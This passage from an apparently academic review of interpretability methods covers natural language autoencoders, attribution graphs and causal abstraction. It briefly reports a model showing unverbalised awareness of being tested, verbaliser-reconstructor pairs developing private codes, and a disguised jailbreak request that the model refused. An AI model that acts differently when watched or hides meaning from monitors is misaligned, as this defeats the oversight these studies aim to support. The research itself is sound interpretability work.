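They also deleted claims one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting a true claim worsened it more on average than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether any particular claim was true. In the Claude networks, the verbaliser invented details at roughly the same rate throughout training, although one might expect the rate to fall if true claims help more.

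### Picking out a state and saying what it does

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the reconstruction test could not have shown that a description explains anything. They imagine a description with two clauses: a certain state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and it is the network deciding to soften bad news. The first clause identifies the state, which is what the reconstructor needs. The second, which they call a characterizing clause, is about the state's function.

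If the reconstructor can rebuild the activation from the first clause alone, the score stays the same when someone deletes the second clause, about softening bad news, or replaces it with a false one about estimating the reader's social class. If the second clause does improve the reconstruction, it raises the score, but a false clause that brought the rebuilt activation equally close to the real one would raise it just as much.

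The design of the reconstructor supports this argument. It contains only the layers up to the one the activation comes from, but the activation's effects depend on later layers. If two networks are identical up to that layer and differ afterwards, the same text produces the same activation in both. That activation might cause one network to soften bad news and have no effect in the other. The same reconstructor would give a description the same score for both networks, even though the clause about softening is true of only one.

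If anything, Šekrst and Geld concede too much in letting the score support the identifying clause. In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, Zhang and Turner (2026) changed the first stage of training for a small open network, Qwen2.5-7B, by asking Claude to make only false statements about each text. Claude mostly obeyed, although it usually quoted the last word correctly. After the main stage, the FVE was 0.68, compared with 0.70 for an autoencoder that started from ordinary guesses. Yet a language model that checked the claims found 99.3 per cent of them implausible.

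The autoencoder with the ordinary start did little better, with 92.4 per cent of its claims implausible. Zhang and Turner suggest that a few true statements account for most of the score. When they trained another autoencoder on only the final paragraph of each description, the one about the last word of the text, it still reached an FVE of 0.67. They also suggest that the reconstructor may learn which false statements tend to go with which texts.

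So a mostly false description can still pick out an activation. People can also pick things out with false descriptions. In an example from the philosopher Keith Donnellan, a guest at a party asks about the man drinking a martini, and everyone knows whom she means even though his glass contains water.

### What the editing experiments test

In the rhyme experiment, changing a few words of a description changed what the network did, which looks like a counterexample to Šekrst and Geld. They reply that "mouse" picks out a different state from "rabbit". Whether that state influences the rhyme is a separate question, which the experimenters answered by altering the network and reading the next line, not by looking at the reconstruction score.

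This reply is right about the score. But the experiments show that some of the words in a description correspond to something the network uses. Replacing "rewarded" with "penalized" changed which numbers the network chose, though the edit did not mention odd numbers. Šekrst and Geld accept that the state affects the choice, but add that the state might be a belief about rewards, a representation of the instructions or a leaning towards certain outputs, and that any of these would respond in the same way.

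Their condition for accepting a characterizing clause is that somebody tests it independently. The clause has to imply what would happen if one altered the state, and researchers have to alter it and see. They suggest doing this with the reconstructor:

- Edit the clause and rebuild the activation.
- If the rebuilt activation doesn't change, mark the clause as unverified.
- If it does change, add the difference to the network and check whether its behaviour changes as the clause implies.

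They would also print the two kinds of clause separately, so that readers can see which part the score supports. This requirement is sensible, and researchers already apply it to other explanations of networks. In one well-known case, they replaced a network's internal representation of "Texas" with that of "California", and the network named Sacramento instead of Austin.

However, a clause could pass the check with the reconstructor and still be false. Suppose the network had not chosen a rhyme at the line break, and the verbaliser's mention of a rabbit was wrong. Adding a direction that means "mouse" might still make the network write about a mouse, because the researchers would have just added that concept. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues noticed this problem, and it is partly why the experiment with odd numbers is valuable. But adding "penalized" might also act as a new instruction rather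 than correct an existing belief.

A better test would remove the state that the clause describes and see whether the behaviour disappears. Šekrst and Geld's condition allows this, since they mention removing a state as well as steering it. Earlier research on Haiku 3.5 also found evidence of planned rhymes, without using a verbaliser.

### Reversing one claim at a time

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) tested whether changing a claim affects the score, using an autoencoder that Anthropic had released for Qwen2.5-7B. A language model picked out 1,517 specific claims from the autoencoder's descriptions and changed them one at a time, leaving the rest of the description as it was. If the reconstruction got noticeably worse, Dingeto counted the claim as grounded, meaning that the reconstruction depended on it.

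The unedited descriptions scored 0.84, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but only about 2 per cent of the claims were grounded. A more lenient threshold raised this to 4.2 per cent, and a stricter one lowered it to 1.6 per cent.

Dingeto calls the 2 per cent a lower bound because the test is not very sensitive. When the activation was known to contain a topic, the test detected it only 28 per cent of the time. The result also calls for caution because most of this autoencoder's claims were probably false to begin with, and replacing one false claim with another need not make the reconstruction worse. The result is therefore better evidence that the specific claims do not affect the reconstruction than that reversing a true claim would leave it unchanged.

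Other edits show that the reconstructor uses a description's general meaning and mostly ignores the particulars. Paraphrasing a description preserved 89 per cent of its score, while blanking out the words that carry its content left only 4 per cent. The reconstructor ignores particulars partly because the activation contains few of them. When Dingeto trained simple formulas to read specific facts from a single activation, they succeeded only about 6 per cent of the time after correcting for chance.

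Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, found a similar contrast in another test of a released autoencoder. The reconstructor ranked the right description above a description of some other activation in all 320 comparisons. But it ranked the original description above a version containing one false claim only 60.2 per cent of the time. With 35 such comparisons and a standard error of 6.7 points, this is hardly distinguishable from chance. Denamganaï also had to assume that the original descriptions were true, which may have made the test harder than it should be. He proposes also training the autoencoder to distinguish true descriptions from similar false ones.

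Dingeto found that false descriptions could still score well in small networks trained on artificial stories. A template generated the stories, so every fact in them was known. In one story, Mia is in a forest with a compass, but the verbaliser's description placed her at a market with a mirror and scored 0.94. Changing "market" or "mirror" to another word lowered the score, so the reconstructor was relying on the false words, which had become a private code between it and the verbaliser.

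Such codes appeared in all five runs with standard training. They mostly stopped working when Dingeto substituted a separately trained reconstructor. Nobody has shown that such codes appear in large networks. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that translating descriptions into French reduced accuracy only slightly, which suggests that their reconstructor relies on the ordinary meaning of the text.

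Dingeto's remedy, called RECAP, is to change the network being explained. During training, the network also learns to keep chosen facts in its activations in a form that simple formulas can read. In the artificial stories, new verbalisers then stated those facts correctly almost every time, and the private codes disappeared.

In Pythia-160M, a small language model, RECAP helped less. The share of stated words that were in the text rose from 6 to 44 per cent. A separate formula that read the activation directly was more reliable than the verbaliser, ranking a true claim above a false one 96 per cent of the time, compared with 82 per cent without RECAP. But this works only for facts that somebody chose in advance, and most of the benefit wears off within a few hundred steps of further training unless the formulas stay in place. The network may also store a fact without using it. In Dingeto's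 tests, altering the relevant activations hardly changed the behaviour. RECAP can therefore make identifying clauses easier to check, but it does not support clauses about function.

### More invention as the score improves

In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) studied what happens to invented claims during training. They applied Anthropic's recipe to three open networks and had a language model check each description at successive stages. The model split the description into claims and looked for support in the text the network had read. It also counted faults in the writing, such as contradictions and unfinished sentences.

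An index that combines unsupported claims with writing faults rose along with the FVE, with a correlation of 0.78 for Qwen, 0.96 for Gemma and 0.90 for Apertus. This contradicts the hope that a higher FVE means a more truthful description. It doesn't show that better reconstruction causes unsupported claims, because any two quantities that rise during training will be correlated.

Lek and colleagues also checked four autoencoders that Anthropic had released. Between 76 and 93 per cent of the claims in the autoencoders' descriptions lacked support in the text, and the Qwen autoencoder that Dingeto had studied had the highest share. These figures may somewhat overstate how many claims were false, because a description can be right about what the network expects next even if nothing in the text so far supports it.

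The same descriptions were still useful: a language model that saw only the description could pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96 per cent of the time. One example suggests how a wrong description can still be informative. The text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, and the verbaliser offered several wrong names, including "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". The surnames resemble the right one, so they might well help a reconstructor.

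Lek and colleagues think part of the problem is that the reconstructor must make a single guess. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west, and that both the activation and the guess have length 1. If the reconstructor guesses east, the squared error is 0 if the activation points east, 4 if it points west, and 2 if it points north or south, which averages 2. If a description correctly narrows the direction to east or west, a guess of east has an error of 0 or 4, which still averages 2. The description rules out half the possibilities without reducing the average error.

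An alternative, Flow-NLA, also gives the reconstructor a blurred copy of the activation, from which it must remove the blur. If the blurred copy points north-east, a description that rules out north now helps the reconstructor. The table shows, for each kind of training, the share of claims that the text does not support.

| Network | Standard training | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% |
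| Gemma 3 12B | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus 8B | 81.3% | 72.8% |

On average, the descriptions remained about as useful as before and had fewer writing faults. This is an improvement, but most claims still lack support. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that the new objective rewards accurate prediction of activations rather than truth, so it can still reward unsupported wording. The objective also doesn't address Šekrst and Geld's objection, because it doesn't involve the later layers of the network.

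### Human reports

Šekrst and Geld compare the verbaliser's descriptions with people's explanations of their own behaviour, which Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson discussed in 1977. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often have no direct access to the processes behind their judgements. When asked for reasons, people may rely on general beliefs about why anyone would make such a choice, and their answers can sound convincing.

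In 2005, Petter Johansson and colleagues asked participants to choose the more attractive of two photographed faces. On some trials, the researchers secretly swapped the photographs before asking for reasons. Many participants did not notice and explained why they preferred a face they had rejected. A later analysis found few systematic differences in language between these explanations and those for real choices.

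Some verbal reports can still be useful despite these results. K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that people can often report the information they are attending to during a task, such as when someone doing mental arithmetic says "carry the three". People's explanations of why they made a decision are less reliable because they require additional inference. In 2011, Fox and colleagues reviewed 94 studies and found that thinking aloud had no detectable effect on how accurately people performed a task, but having to describe or explain their thinking did change their performance.

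This resembles the distinction between identifying a state and saying what it does. A description that mentions "rabbit" at the line break is more like someone saying "carry the three" during arithmetic, and one about deciding to soften bad news is more like someone's stated reason for preferring a face. Šekrst and Geld point out that the analogy is loose. The person doing arithmetic reports on the task while performing it, whereas the verbaliser is a separate copy of the network that interprets one stored activation afterwards. It is closer to an observer who guesses at someone else's thoughts and writes them in the first person.

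Johansson's team knew which photograph each participant had chosen, so they could tell that the explanations were wrong. Researchers often lack such a record for a network. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used descriptions to look for signs that Opus 4.6 represented a situation as a test but did not mention this in its answer. They found such signs in more than 5 per cent of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. On 7 of those 10, the network never mentioned being tested. When the researchers made the prompts more realistic, the frequency of these signs generally fell or stayed the same.

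Šekrst and Geld accept that some state of the network distinguishes tests from ordinary use. They doubt that this shows a belief about being tested, because a state that only detected artificial-looking prompts would change in the same way. One could separate these explanations by using clumsy, artificial prompts from real users and polished, realistic ones from tests, then checking whether the state depends on how artificial a prompt looks or on whether it comes from a test.

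## Simpler models used to explain networks

Even a true verbal description of one activation leaves out how the network gets from that activation to its answer. Researchers who want to know the steps therefore build a simpler model of the network and trace them there. Kaplan and Craver asked whether the parts of a model in neuroscience correspond to anything in the system being modeled, and the same question applies here.

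### A readable substitute for the neurons

In each layer of Claude Haiku 3.5, a small language model that Anthropic released in 2024, attention moves information between the words of the text, and a block of neurons then processes the information at each word. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained a more readable substitute for these neurons, made up of features. Each feature reads the activations at one layer and can add to the neurons' output at that layer and every later one. Training reduces the sum of two terms, the squared difference between the substitute's output and the real neurons' output, and a penalty for having many features active at once. The largest version for Haiku has 30 million features, but only about 235 are active at a given word.

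Keeping a network's attention and replacing its neurons with the substitute gives a replacement model, which can run on any text. It matches the network only roughly. For a smaller network with 18 layers, the two had the same most likely next word in 50 per cent of test cases, which excluded cases that the network got wrong and easy ones where it was at least 80 per cent confident. For Haiku, the substitute's normalised error was 21.7 per cent, where 0 would be a perfect copy of the neurons' output.

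To explain a particular answer, the researchers add corrections to the simpler model. If the real neurons put out 5.0 at some point and the features give only 4.2, they add 0.8. They also fix the attention at the values it had in the network. The corrected model then gives exactly the network's output for that text. The corrections guarantee this match and differ from text to text, so the match is not evidence that the model and the network work in the same way.

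The researchers use the corrected model to draw an attribution graph, which shows how much each feature contributes to the others and to the answer. A contribution is the earlier feature's activation multiplied by a weight. In an example with invented numbers, a "Texas" feature has an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.5 to a feature that promotes the word "Austin", while a "say a capital" feature has an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.2 to the same feature. The contributions are 1.0 and 0.6, so the "Austin" feature receives 1.6. If its threshold is 1, it becomes active.

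A full graph can have millions of arrows even for a short text. Removing the least important nodes typically makes it ten times smaller, but it then explains about a fifth less of the behaviour. Hundreds of nodes often remain, so the researchers group similar ones by hand.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used this method to study how Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The network might first work out that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin, or it might have memorised a direct link between the two cities.

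In the graph, "Dallas" features excite "Texas" features, and "capital" features excite features that promote the name of a capital. Both paths lead to features that promote "Austin". The researchers also found signs of a shortcut alongside the two steps.

They then altered the network itself. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but hardly changed the "say a capital" features, and the network named other state capitals. Suppressing the "say a capital" features made the network give answers that weren't capitals.

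In the best-known test, the team drew a second graph for the same sentence with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas", and found a group of "California" features where the first graph had "Texas" features. When they ran the Dallas sentence again with the "Texas" features suppressed and the "California" ones activated, the network answered "Sacramento". Similar swaps worked with places that aren't American states, though some needed a stronger intervention.

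Only part of this evidence comes from the network:

| Evidence | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| The arrows from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "Austin" | The replacement model |
| Which direction in the activations to treat as "Texas" | The replacement model |
| The label "Texas" | People reading texts that activate the features |
| The answer "Sacramento" after the swap | The network |

The last row matters most because the researchers added only California, and the network supplied the capital, Sacramento. In the rhyme experiment, the network wrote about the mouse that researchers had just added. Šekrst and Geld agree that a replacement with the wrong steps would tend to predict effects that then fail to appear in the network. They add that this reduces the dependence on the replacement but does not remove it, because the features the researchers altered belong to the replacement.

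The other effects of these interventions are weaker evidence. The method holds the activations in the altered layers at chosen values, so some of the predicted effects on features within those layers are bound to appear. Lindsey's team therefore relies mainly on the network's final answers. Ameisen's team says it typically tries several ranges of layers and uses the one with the largest effect, a choice that favours the graph.

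Ameisen and colleagues tested the corrected replacement more systematically, with less encouraging results. They made the same changes in the replacement and in the network and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a similarity of about 0.8 on a scale where 1 is identical and 0 is unrelated. The differences grew from layer to layer, especially in the size of the effects. The replacement is therefore fairly reliable for predicting a feature's effects in the next layer, but much less so for predicting them many layers later.

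### Where the method fails

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published examples from these successes, and they think that even these examples capture only a small fraction of what the network does. *Circuit-Tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) provides a software library for the method, which other researchers can use to look for further successes and failures in networks with public weights.

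Many failures come from holding the attention fixed. Asked in which year the Second World War ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C, Haiku correctly picks B. The graph traces this answer to a feature that is active after "(B)" when B is the right option. It doesn't show how the network recognised 1945 as the right year, because that happens when the network computes where to attend, which the graph treats as given.

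In other cases, corrections dominate. For example, someone disguised a request for password-stealing software with erratic capitals and scrambled words, and Haiku refused it. Nearly all the nodes on the disguised words were corrections, which have no incoming arrows and no readable meaning. The researchers could see features connected with refusing but couldn't trace what had activated them.

### The labels on the nodes

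An attribution graph without labels would still contain every number needed to calculate the answer, but a reader would learn only that one numbered node excites another. The explanation "Dallas, then Texas, then Austin" depends on the words people put on the nodes. The team wrote most of these labels by hand because they found this more reliable than automatic labeling, and they describe the labels as "very rough interpretations".

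An experiment like the one with Dallas can give the expected answer even if a label is wrong. Suppose that a feature labelled "California" responded instead to Sacramento and the area around it. Activating it could produce "Sacramento" without any step from a state to its capital. The answer alone can't rule this out, although nothing suggests that it happened, and the team at least fixed the labels and groups before measuring the effects.

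Ameisen's team found mistakes of this kind when they studied how Haiku adds 36 and 59. The network uses parallel paths, in which some features track the rough size of the sum and others its last digit, and together they give 95. One feature on the last-digit path is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. The researchers had wrongly concluded from ordinary texts that it was active whenever a sum ended in 5.

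The two labels give different predictions for 31 + 54, where the sum ends in 5 but neither number contains a 6 or 9. They give the same prediction for 36 + 59, so suppressing the feature there would disturb the answer whichever label is right. The wrong label would also lead a reader to think that the network had already computed the last digit of the sum at that step, when it had only detected one pair of digits that leads to it.

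The researchers found the mistake by checking features on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The same kind of check isn't possible for a feature that seems to represent harmful requests, because nobody can list all the cases. Labels can also be too broad. Twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" had no active feature in common, so a feature labelled "say 'during'" must stand for something narrower.

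The same experiment shows how easily a verbal explanation can go beyond the evidence. When the team suppressed the features for the final 6, the network answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9. By that reasoning, suppressing the final 9 should have given 92, since 6 and 6 make 12, but the network answered 91.

### Same outputs, different steps

A replacement can therefore reach the network's answer by steps that the network doesn't take. As Ayonrinde and Jaburi define the terms, an explanation has behavioural faithfulness if it produces the same outputs as the network. It has explanatory faithfulness to the extent that its intermediate values at each layer closely match the network's activations over some range of inputs.

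Two programs can add three numbers, x, y and z, in different orders. The left-first program calculates x + y and then adds z, while the right-first program calculates y + z and then adds x. Both give the same output for every input, such as 6 for (1, 2, 3), so testing their outputs cannot distinguish them.

In a tiny network with two neurons between its input and output, one neuron calculates x + y, the other passes on z, and the output is their sum. Both programs have perfect behavioural faithfulness to this network. For the input (1, 2, 3), both neurons have an activation of 3. The left-first program has an intermediate value of 3, which matches the first neuron. The right-first program lacks explanatory faithfulness because its intermediate value of 5 appears nowhere in the network.

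Anthropic's replacement model is trained to copy the output of every block of neurons, which is a much stricter requirement than copying the final answer. But its features can write to many later layers at once, while the network's neurons write only to their own. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a version with a separate substitute for each layer showed a path through seven successive "Copenhagen" features, which the cross-layer version merged into features in the first layer. Merging makes the graph easier to read, but if the network builds up "Copenhagen" step by step, the graph leaves those steps out.

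Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition also depends on the range of inputs. Ameisen's team points out that a substitute could copy the neurons perfectly on every training text and still have learned a different rule, and the difference would show only on unusual texts.

### Interventions that have to agree

A real network would probably spread the value of x + y over many neurons, so comparing it with the program's value requires a translation. Causal abstraction is a theory of when such a translation is good enough. It extends the matching condition from the example of the two rooms to interventions:

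τ(N(i)) = M(ω(i))

N(i) is the state the network reaches after intervention i, and M(j) is the state the simple model reaches after intervention j. The function τ translates states of the network into states of the model, and ω does the same for interventions. Intervening on the network and translating the resulting state must give the same state as translating the intervention and carrying it out in the model, so τ(N(i)) = M(ω(i)).

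*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) sets out the strictest version, in which each variable of the model has its own group of neurons. No neuron belongs to more than one group, and some may not belong to any group that matters.

Researchers usually test the condition by borrowing a value from another input. The tiny network and the two programs can serve as the example again, with (1, 2, 3) as the main input and (4, 5, 7) as the source of the borrowed value.

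| What runs on (1, 2, 3) | Borrowed from (4, 5, 7) | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Left-first program | x + y = 9 | 9 + 3 = 12 |
| Right-first program | y + z = 12 | 1 + 12 = 13 |
| Network | First neuron, 9 | 9 + 3 = 12 |
| Network | Second neuron, 7 | 3 + 7 = 10 |
| Network | Both neurons | 9 + 7 = 16 |

The network matches the left-first program when it takes the first neuron's activation from another input. No choice of neurons gives the 13 that the right-first program requires. A cleverer translation wouldn't help, because the inputs (1, 2, 3) and (2, 1, 3) give the same two activations but have different values of y + z, so y + z can't be recovered from the activations.

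With a large network, researchers make many such swaps and report how often the network gives the answer that the simple model predicts. They call this share the interchange intervention accuracy. They usually have a computer search for the translation that makes as many swaps as possible give the predicted answer, then test it on swaps not used in the search.

### When the translation does the work

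The search can match a program to a network even when the program does not describe the network's steps. Suppose another tiny network has three neurons that copy x, y and z, and an output that adds all three at once. Neither program describes its steps. But we can translate the three activations into x, the sum y + z and the difference y − z. For (1, 2, 3) these are 1, 5 and −1. If we replace the 5 with the borrowed 12 and translate back, y becomes 5.5 and z becomes 6.5. The network's output is then 13, the same as the right-first program's output after the same replacement. A similar translation makes the left-first program fit as well.

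This is fairly harmless for addition, since the grouping doesn't change the sum. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves, much more generally, that if the translation may be arbitrarily complex, practically any simple model that gives the same outputs as a network will pass the test of borrowed values.

The proof's main conditions are that every layer keeps all the information about the input, and that at every layer some set of activations would lead to each possible output. The network with two neurons doesn't meet the first condition. When the conditions hold, the translation can work like a lookup table: it can identify the original input from the activations, compute what the simple model would output after the swap, and choose activations that make the network give that output. The simple model's steps are then in the translation, so the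 network need not contain them.

The researchers also showed that a computer can find such translations in practice. One experiment used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". Their simple model has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second. The model then picks the other person. They tried to match this model to Pythia networks, open language models with 31 million to 410 million weights.

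With a complex translation, the match was practically perfect even for networks whose weights were still random. Such networks have learned nothing and can't do the task, so the translation must have supplied the ability to do it. The experiment therefore goes further than the theorem, which assumes that the network gives the right answers.

In a second task, a small network had to decide whether two pairs of items were alike in the sense that both pairs matched or neither did. Where the network seemed to do its work depended on the translations allowed. With translations that use only weighted sums, the simple model's variables were easy to find in the early layers and much harder to find in the third. With complex translations, the match was nearly perfect in every layer, and it exceeded 80 per cent in a random network.

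The search doesn't always succeed, though. For a simple model that copies the first item and then does everything else in one step, accuracy stayed at about 50 per cent with every translation. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their translation wasn't powerful enough. The theorem guarantees that a suitable translation exists, but training may not find it.

### Restricting the translation

Most researchers avoid the problem by allowing only linear translations, which use weighted sums, as Cao and Yamins do when they compare two monkeys' brains. In the experiment with Juana and Kristi, the linear match for the largest Pythia network was poor at first and improved roughly as the network learned the task, as one would hope. Sutter and colleagues find this intuitively persuasive but say they can't justify it formally. In some cases, the linear match was better than the network's own performance,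 so even a linear translation may do part of the task.

The restriction is reasonable only if networks store their variables linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that no trained large language model was then known to store variables non-linearly. But small networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols do. Researchers who look only for linear representations in large networks may be less likely to notice non-linear ones.

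*Parasite Features* (2026) shows that linear translations can also mislead, by combining unrelated features to imitate the variable a researcher is looking for. In one example, the grammatical gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural. Researchers can guard against this with stricter translations that only rotate the activations, but these failed to find meaningful variables in tasks that needed more flexibility.

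Some restrictions concern more than the shape of the translation. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) uses linear maps that can't enlarge what they act on, which should stop a translation from working by amplifying a weak signal. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) recommends giving every variable a separate group of parts, penalising translations that ignore a real influence, and altering several variables at once. It notes that these measures make contrived translations less likely but don't rule them out.

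Testing the translation on a new kind of input seems more promising, because it doesn't require knowing in advance how the network stores information. Sutter and colleagues found that the match held for new sentences with the same names used to find the translation, but collapsed when the names were different. Another sensible check is to run the same search on a network with random weights. If the simple model fits that network equally well, its fit to the trained one proves very little.

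The result weakens some evidence more than other evidence. Lindsey's team took the "California" features from a different sentence, rather than searching for a translation that would produce "Sacramento", and they used a substitute that Ameisen's team had trained only to copy the neurons. A lookup table for state capitals could hardly have got in that way. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition of explanatory faithfulness is more vulnerable to the result, because whether a program's steps "closely match" a network's depends on which translations one accepts. The three-neuron network matches both programs under one choice of translations and neither under another.

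### Replacement models and laboratory animals

Šekrst and Geld compare the replacement model to a model organism, a species such as the mouse that biologists study in place of another. In both cases, researchers examine something convenient and draw conclusions about something else because they assume the two are similar. Šekrst and Geld say people often question this assumption but seldom test it, and that biologists took about a century to spell it out.

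The comparison fits the reasoning well, but the grounds for expecting similarity differ. Mice and people inherited much of their biology from common ancestors, so a biologist has some reason to expect a shared mechanism before doing any experiment. A replacement model has no such shared history with the network and resembles it only to the extent that its training made it similar. That training also rewarded having few active features, which the network's training did not, so a tidy graph may partly reflect the reward.

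Researchers can check a replacement model against the network far more thoroughly than biologists can check a mouse against a person, because they can make the same change in the replacement and the network, on as many texts as they like, and measure how far the results differ. Šekrst and Geld write that a substitute counts as faithful if its outputs match, which overlooks the comparisons that Ameisen's team made after altering both the replacement and the network. But those comparisons also show that the resemblance gets worse over several layers, so a conclusion about a long chain of steps needs its own test in the network.

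Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, apply the comparison to the network itself. They argue that complex networks are best studied as biologists study organisms, by finding their working parts and altering them. Their example is CLIP, a network that matches pictures with text, which classified an apple as a phone when somebody stuck a paper label saying "phone" on it. Ordinary tests hadn't predicted this mistake, but it made sense once researchers found neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. This approach studies the network directly, so it doesn't depend on a substitute.

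Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, instead use language models as stand-ins for people, to suggest hypotheses about how people process language. Their critics object that a network can match human behaviour without using the same algorithm. Futrell and Mahowald largely accept this and treat what they find in networks as hypotheses about the brain that still need testing. Lindsey's team likewise treats an attribution graph as a hypothesis about the network until somebody has altered the network and seen the predicted effect.

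## Standards for judging an explanation, applied to one network

People may disagree about whether an attribution graph explains anything, even when it passes its tests in the network, because they want different things from an explanation. Two groups of researchers have tried to define what an explanation should do.

### Five guidelines and a list of virtues

Colaço, Poldrack and colleagues, in *Do DNNs explain the visual system?*, take up the dispute over deep neural networks (DNNs) that predict how neurons in the visual cortex respond. (Here, again, the brain is the target.) They think the question in their title is badly posed until the people arguing about it have done five things:

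1. Define "explanation".
2. Specify what about the system they want to explain.
3. Say which of the model's properties are supposed to explain it.
4. Judge how much of an explanation the model provides.
5. Clarify how much of this has to be intelligible, and to whom.

The third guideline matters because nobody attributes every property of a model to its target. Many modellers claim that successive layers of a network correspond to successive brain areas, but none claims that a layer has as many units as an area has neurons. Sexton and Love tested the claim about layers in 2022 by mapping recorded brain activity onto a network. Even activity from earlier visual areas reproduced the network's performance only when they mapped it to a late layer. This result counts against the claimed correspondence, but not against modellers who never claimed it.

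Ayonrinde and Jaburi set out standards for choosing between rival explanations of a network. They start from a case in which two groups studied networks trained on the same task and proposed incompatible mechanisms. They count an explanation as valid only if it is about the network itself and not the software around it, refers to things that exist in the network, gives a causal chain without gaps, and makes predictions that could fail. They would then judge valid explanations by about a dozen virtues drawn from several traditions in the philosophy of science.

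Ayonrinde and Jaburi rank three of these highest. The first is simplicity, though they admit that nobody has settled how to measure it. The second is fruitfulness, which means giving a high probability to observations that the explanation's author didn't have. The third is being hard to vary, an idea they take from the physicist David Deutsch. An explanation is hard to vary if changing its details would spoil it. In a Greek myth, winter comes because the goddess Demeter grieves whenever her daughter is away in the underworld. This explanation is easy to vary, because either character could be replaced without changing the predictions. The tilt of the earth's axis is a hard explanation to vary, and it also implies that Australia has its summer during the European winter.

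One way to make "hard to vary" precise is to score an explanation by taking the logarithm of its accuracy and subtracting its complexity, both in bits. The explanation is hard to vary if every small edit lowers its score. For example, an edit that improves the accuracy term by 2 bits but adds 10 bits of complexity lowers the score by 8 bits.

They rank these three virtues highest because they think it is hard for an explanation to be good without them. They also regard all the virtues as signs that an explanation is true.

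The two proposals disagree about how much to settle in advance. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept only causal mechanisms as valid explanations of networks, while Colaço and colleagues also allow explanations that place a system in a class of similar ones, as Ross does with neurons. Craver is one of Colaço's co-authors, but the guidelines don't require his view. Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat an explanation as either valid or not, whereas Colaço and colleagues prefer to ask how much a model explains, since every model is partial. They also treat intelligibility as a separate question, because it depends on the audience and can change as people get used to an idea.

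### Adding on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, which means giving the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. For 60 and 70, the answer is 17. The network trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs and learned to answer almost all the others correctly.

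The method is easier to follow with modulus 5. The numbers 0 to 4 are placed around a circle, 72 degrees apart, so 3 is at 216 degrees and 4 is at 288. The two angles add up to 504 degrees, which is one full turn plus 144 degrees, the position of 2. This is the right answer, because 3 plus 4 is 7, and 7 divided by 5 leaves a remainder of 2.

The network scores every candidate answer c and outputs the one with the highest score. For 3 + 4, the score of c is cos(2π(3 + 4 − c)/5).

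| Candidate c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 |

A cosine equals 1 only when its angle is a whole number of turns, and among these candidates this happens only for c = 2.

The network doesn't store angles. It stores the coordinates of each number on the circle, which are the cosine and sine of its angle, and on Nanda's account it combines them by multiplying:

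cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y

For 3 and 4, this gives (−0.81 × 0.31) − (−0.59 × −0.95) = −0.81, the cosine of 144 degrees. A similar identity gives the sine.

With 113 numbers, one circle isn't enough, because an answer that was wrong by one place would score 0.998. The network therefore uses five circles and arranges the numbers in a different order on each. The full formula adds up five cosines:

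score(c) = Σ αₖ · cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), for k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52

The researchers call these values of k the key frequencies, and αₖ is the strength of each. If all the strengths are 1, the right answer scores 5 and no wrong answer scores more than 2.6.

### Three explanations of the network

One could explain this network with a sentence ("it places the numbers on a circle and computes the answer from their positions"), with the formula and the steps behind it, or with the full list of weights.

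| | Sentence | Formula | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does it predict? | The numbers form a circle inside the network | Every candidate's score, approximately | Every score, exactly |
| Do its steps match the network's? | It is too vague to tell | Largely, on Nanda's evidence | Yes, trivially |
| What intervention would refute it? | Removing the circle without harming the answers | Removing a key frequency without harming the answers | None, if the list is correct |
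| Who can use it? | Almost anyone | People who know some trigonometry | People with a computer |

The sentence doesn't help predict the network's answers, since anyone who knows that the network adds modulo 113 can work them out without it. It is also slightly wrong, because there are five circles.

The formula accounts for 95 per cent of the variation in the network's scores. To check the steps behind it, Nanda and colleagues looked for ten directions in the neurons' activations, one for the cosine and one for the sine of each key frequency. The activations along each direction varied with a + b as the formula requires, and this pattern explained more than 90 per cent of their variation.

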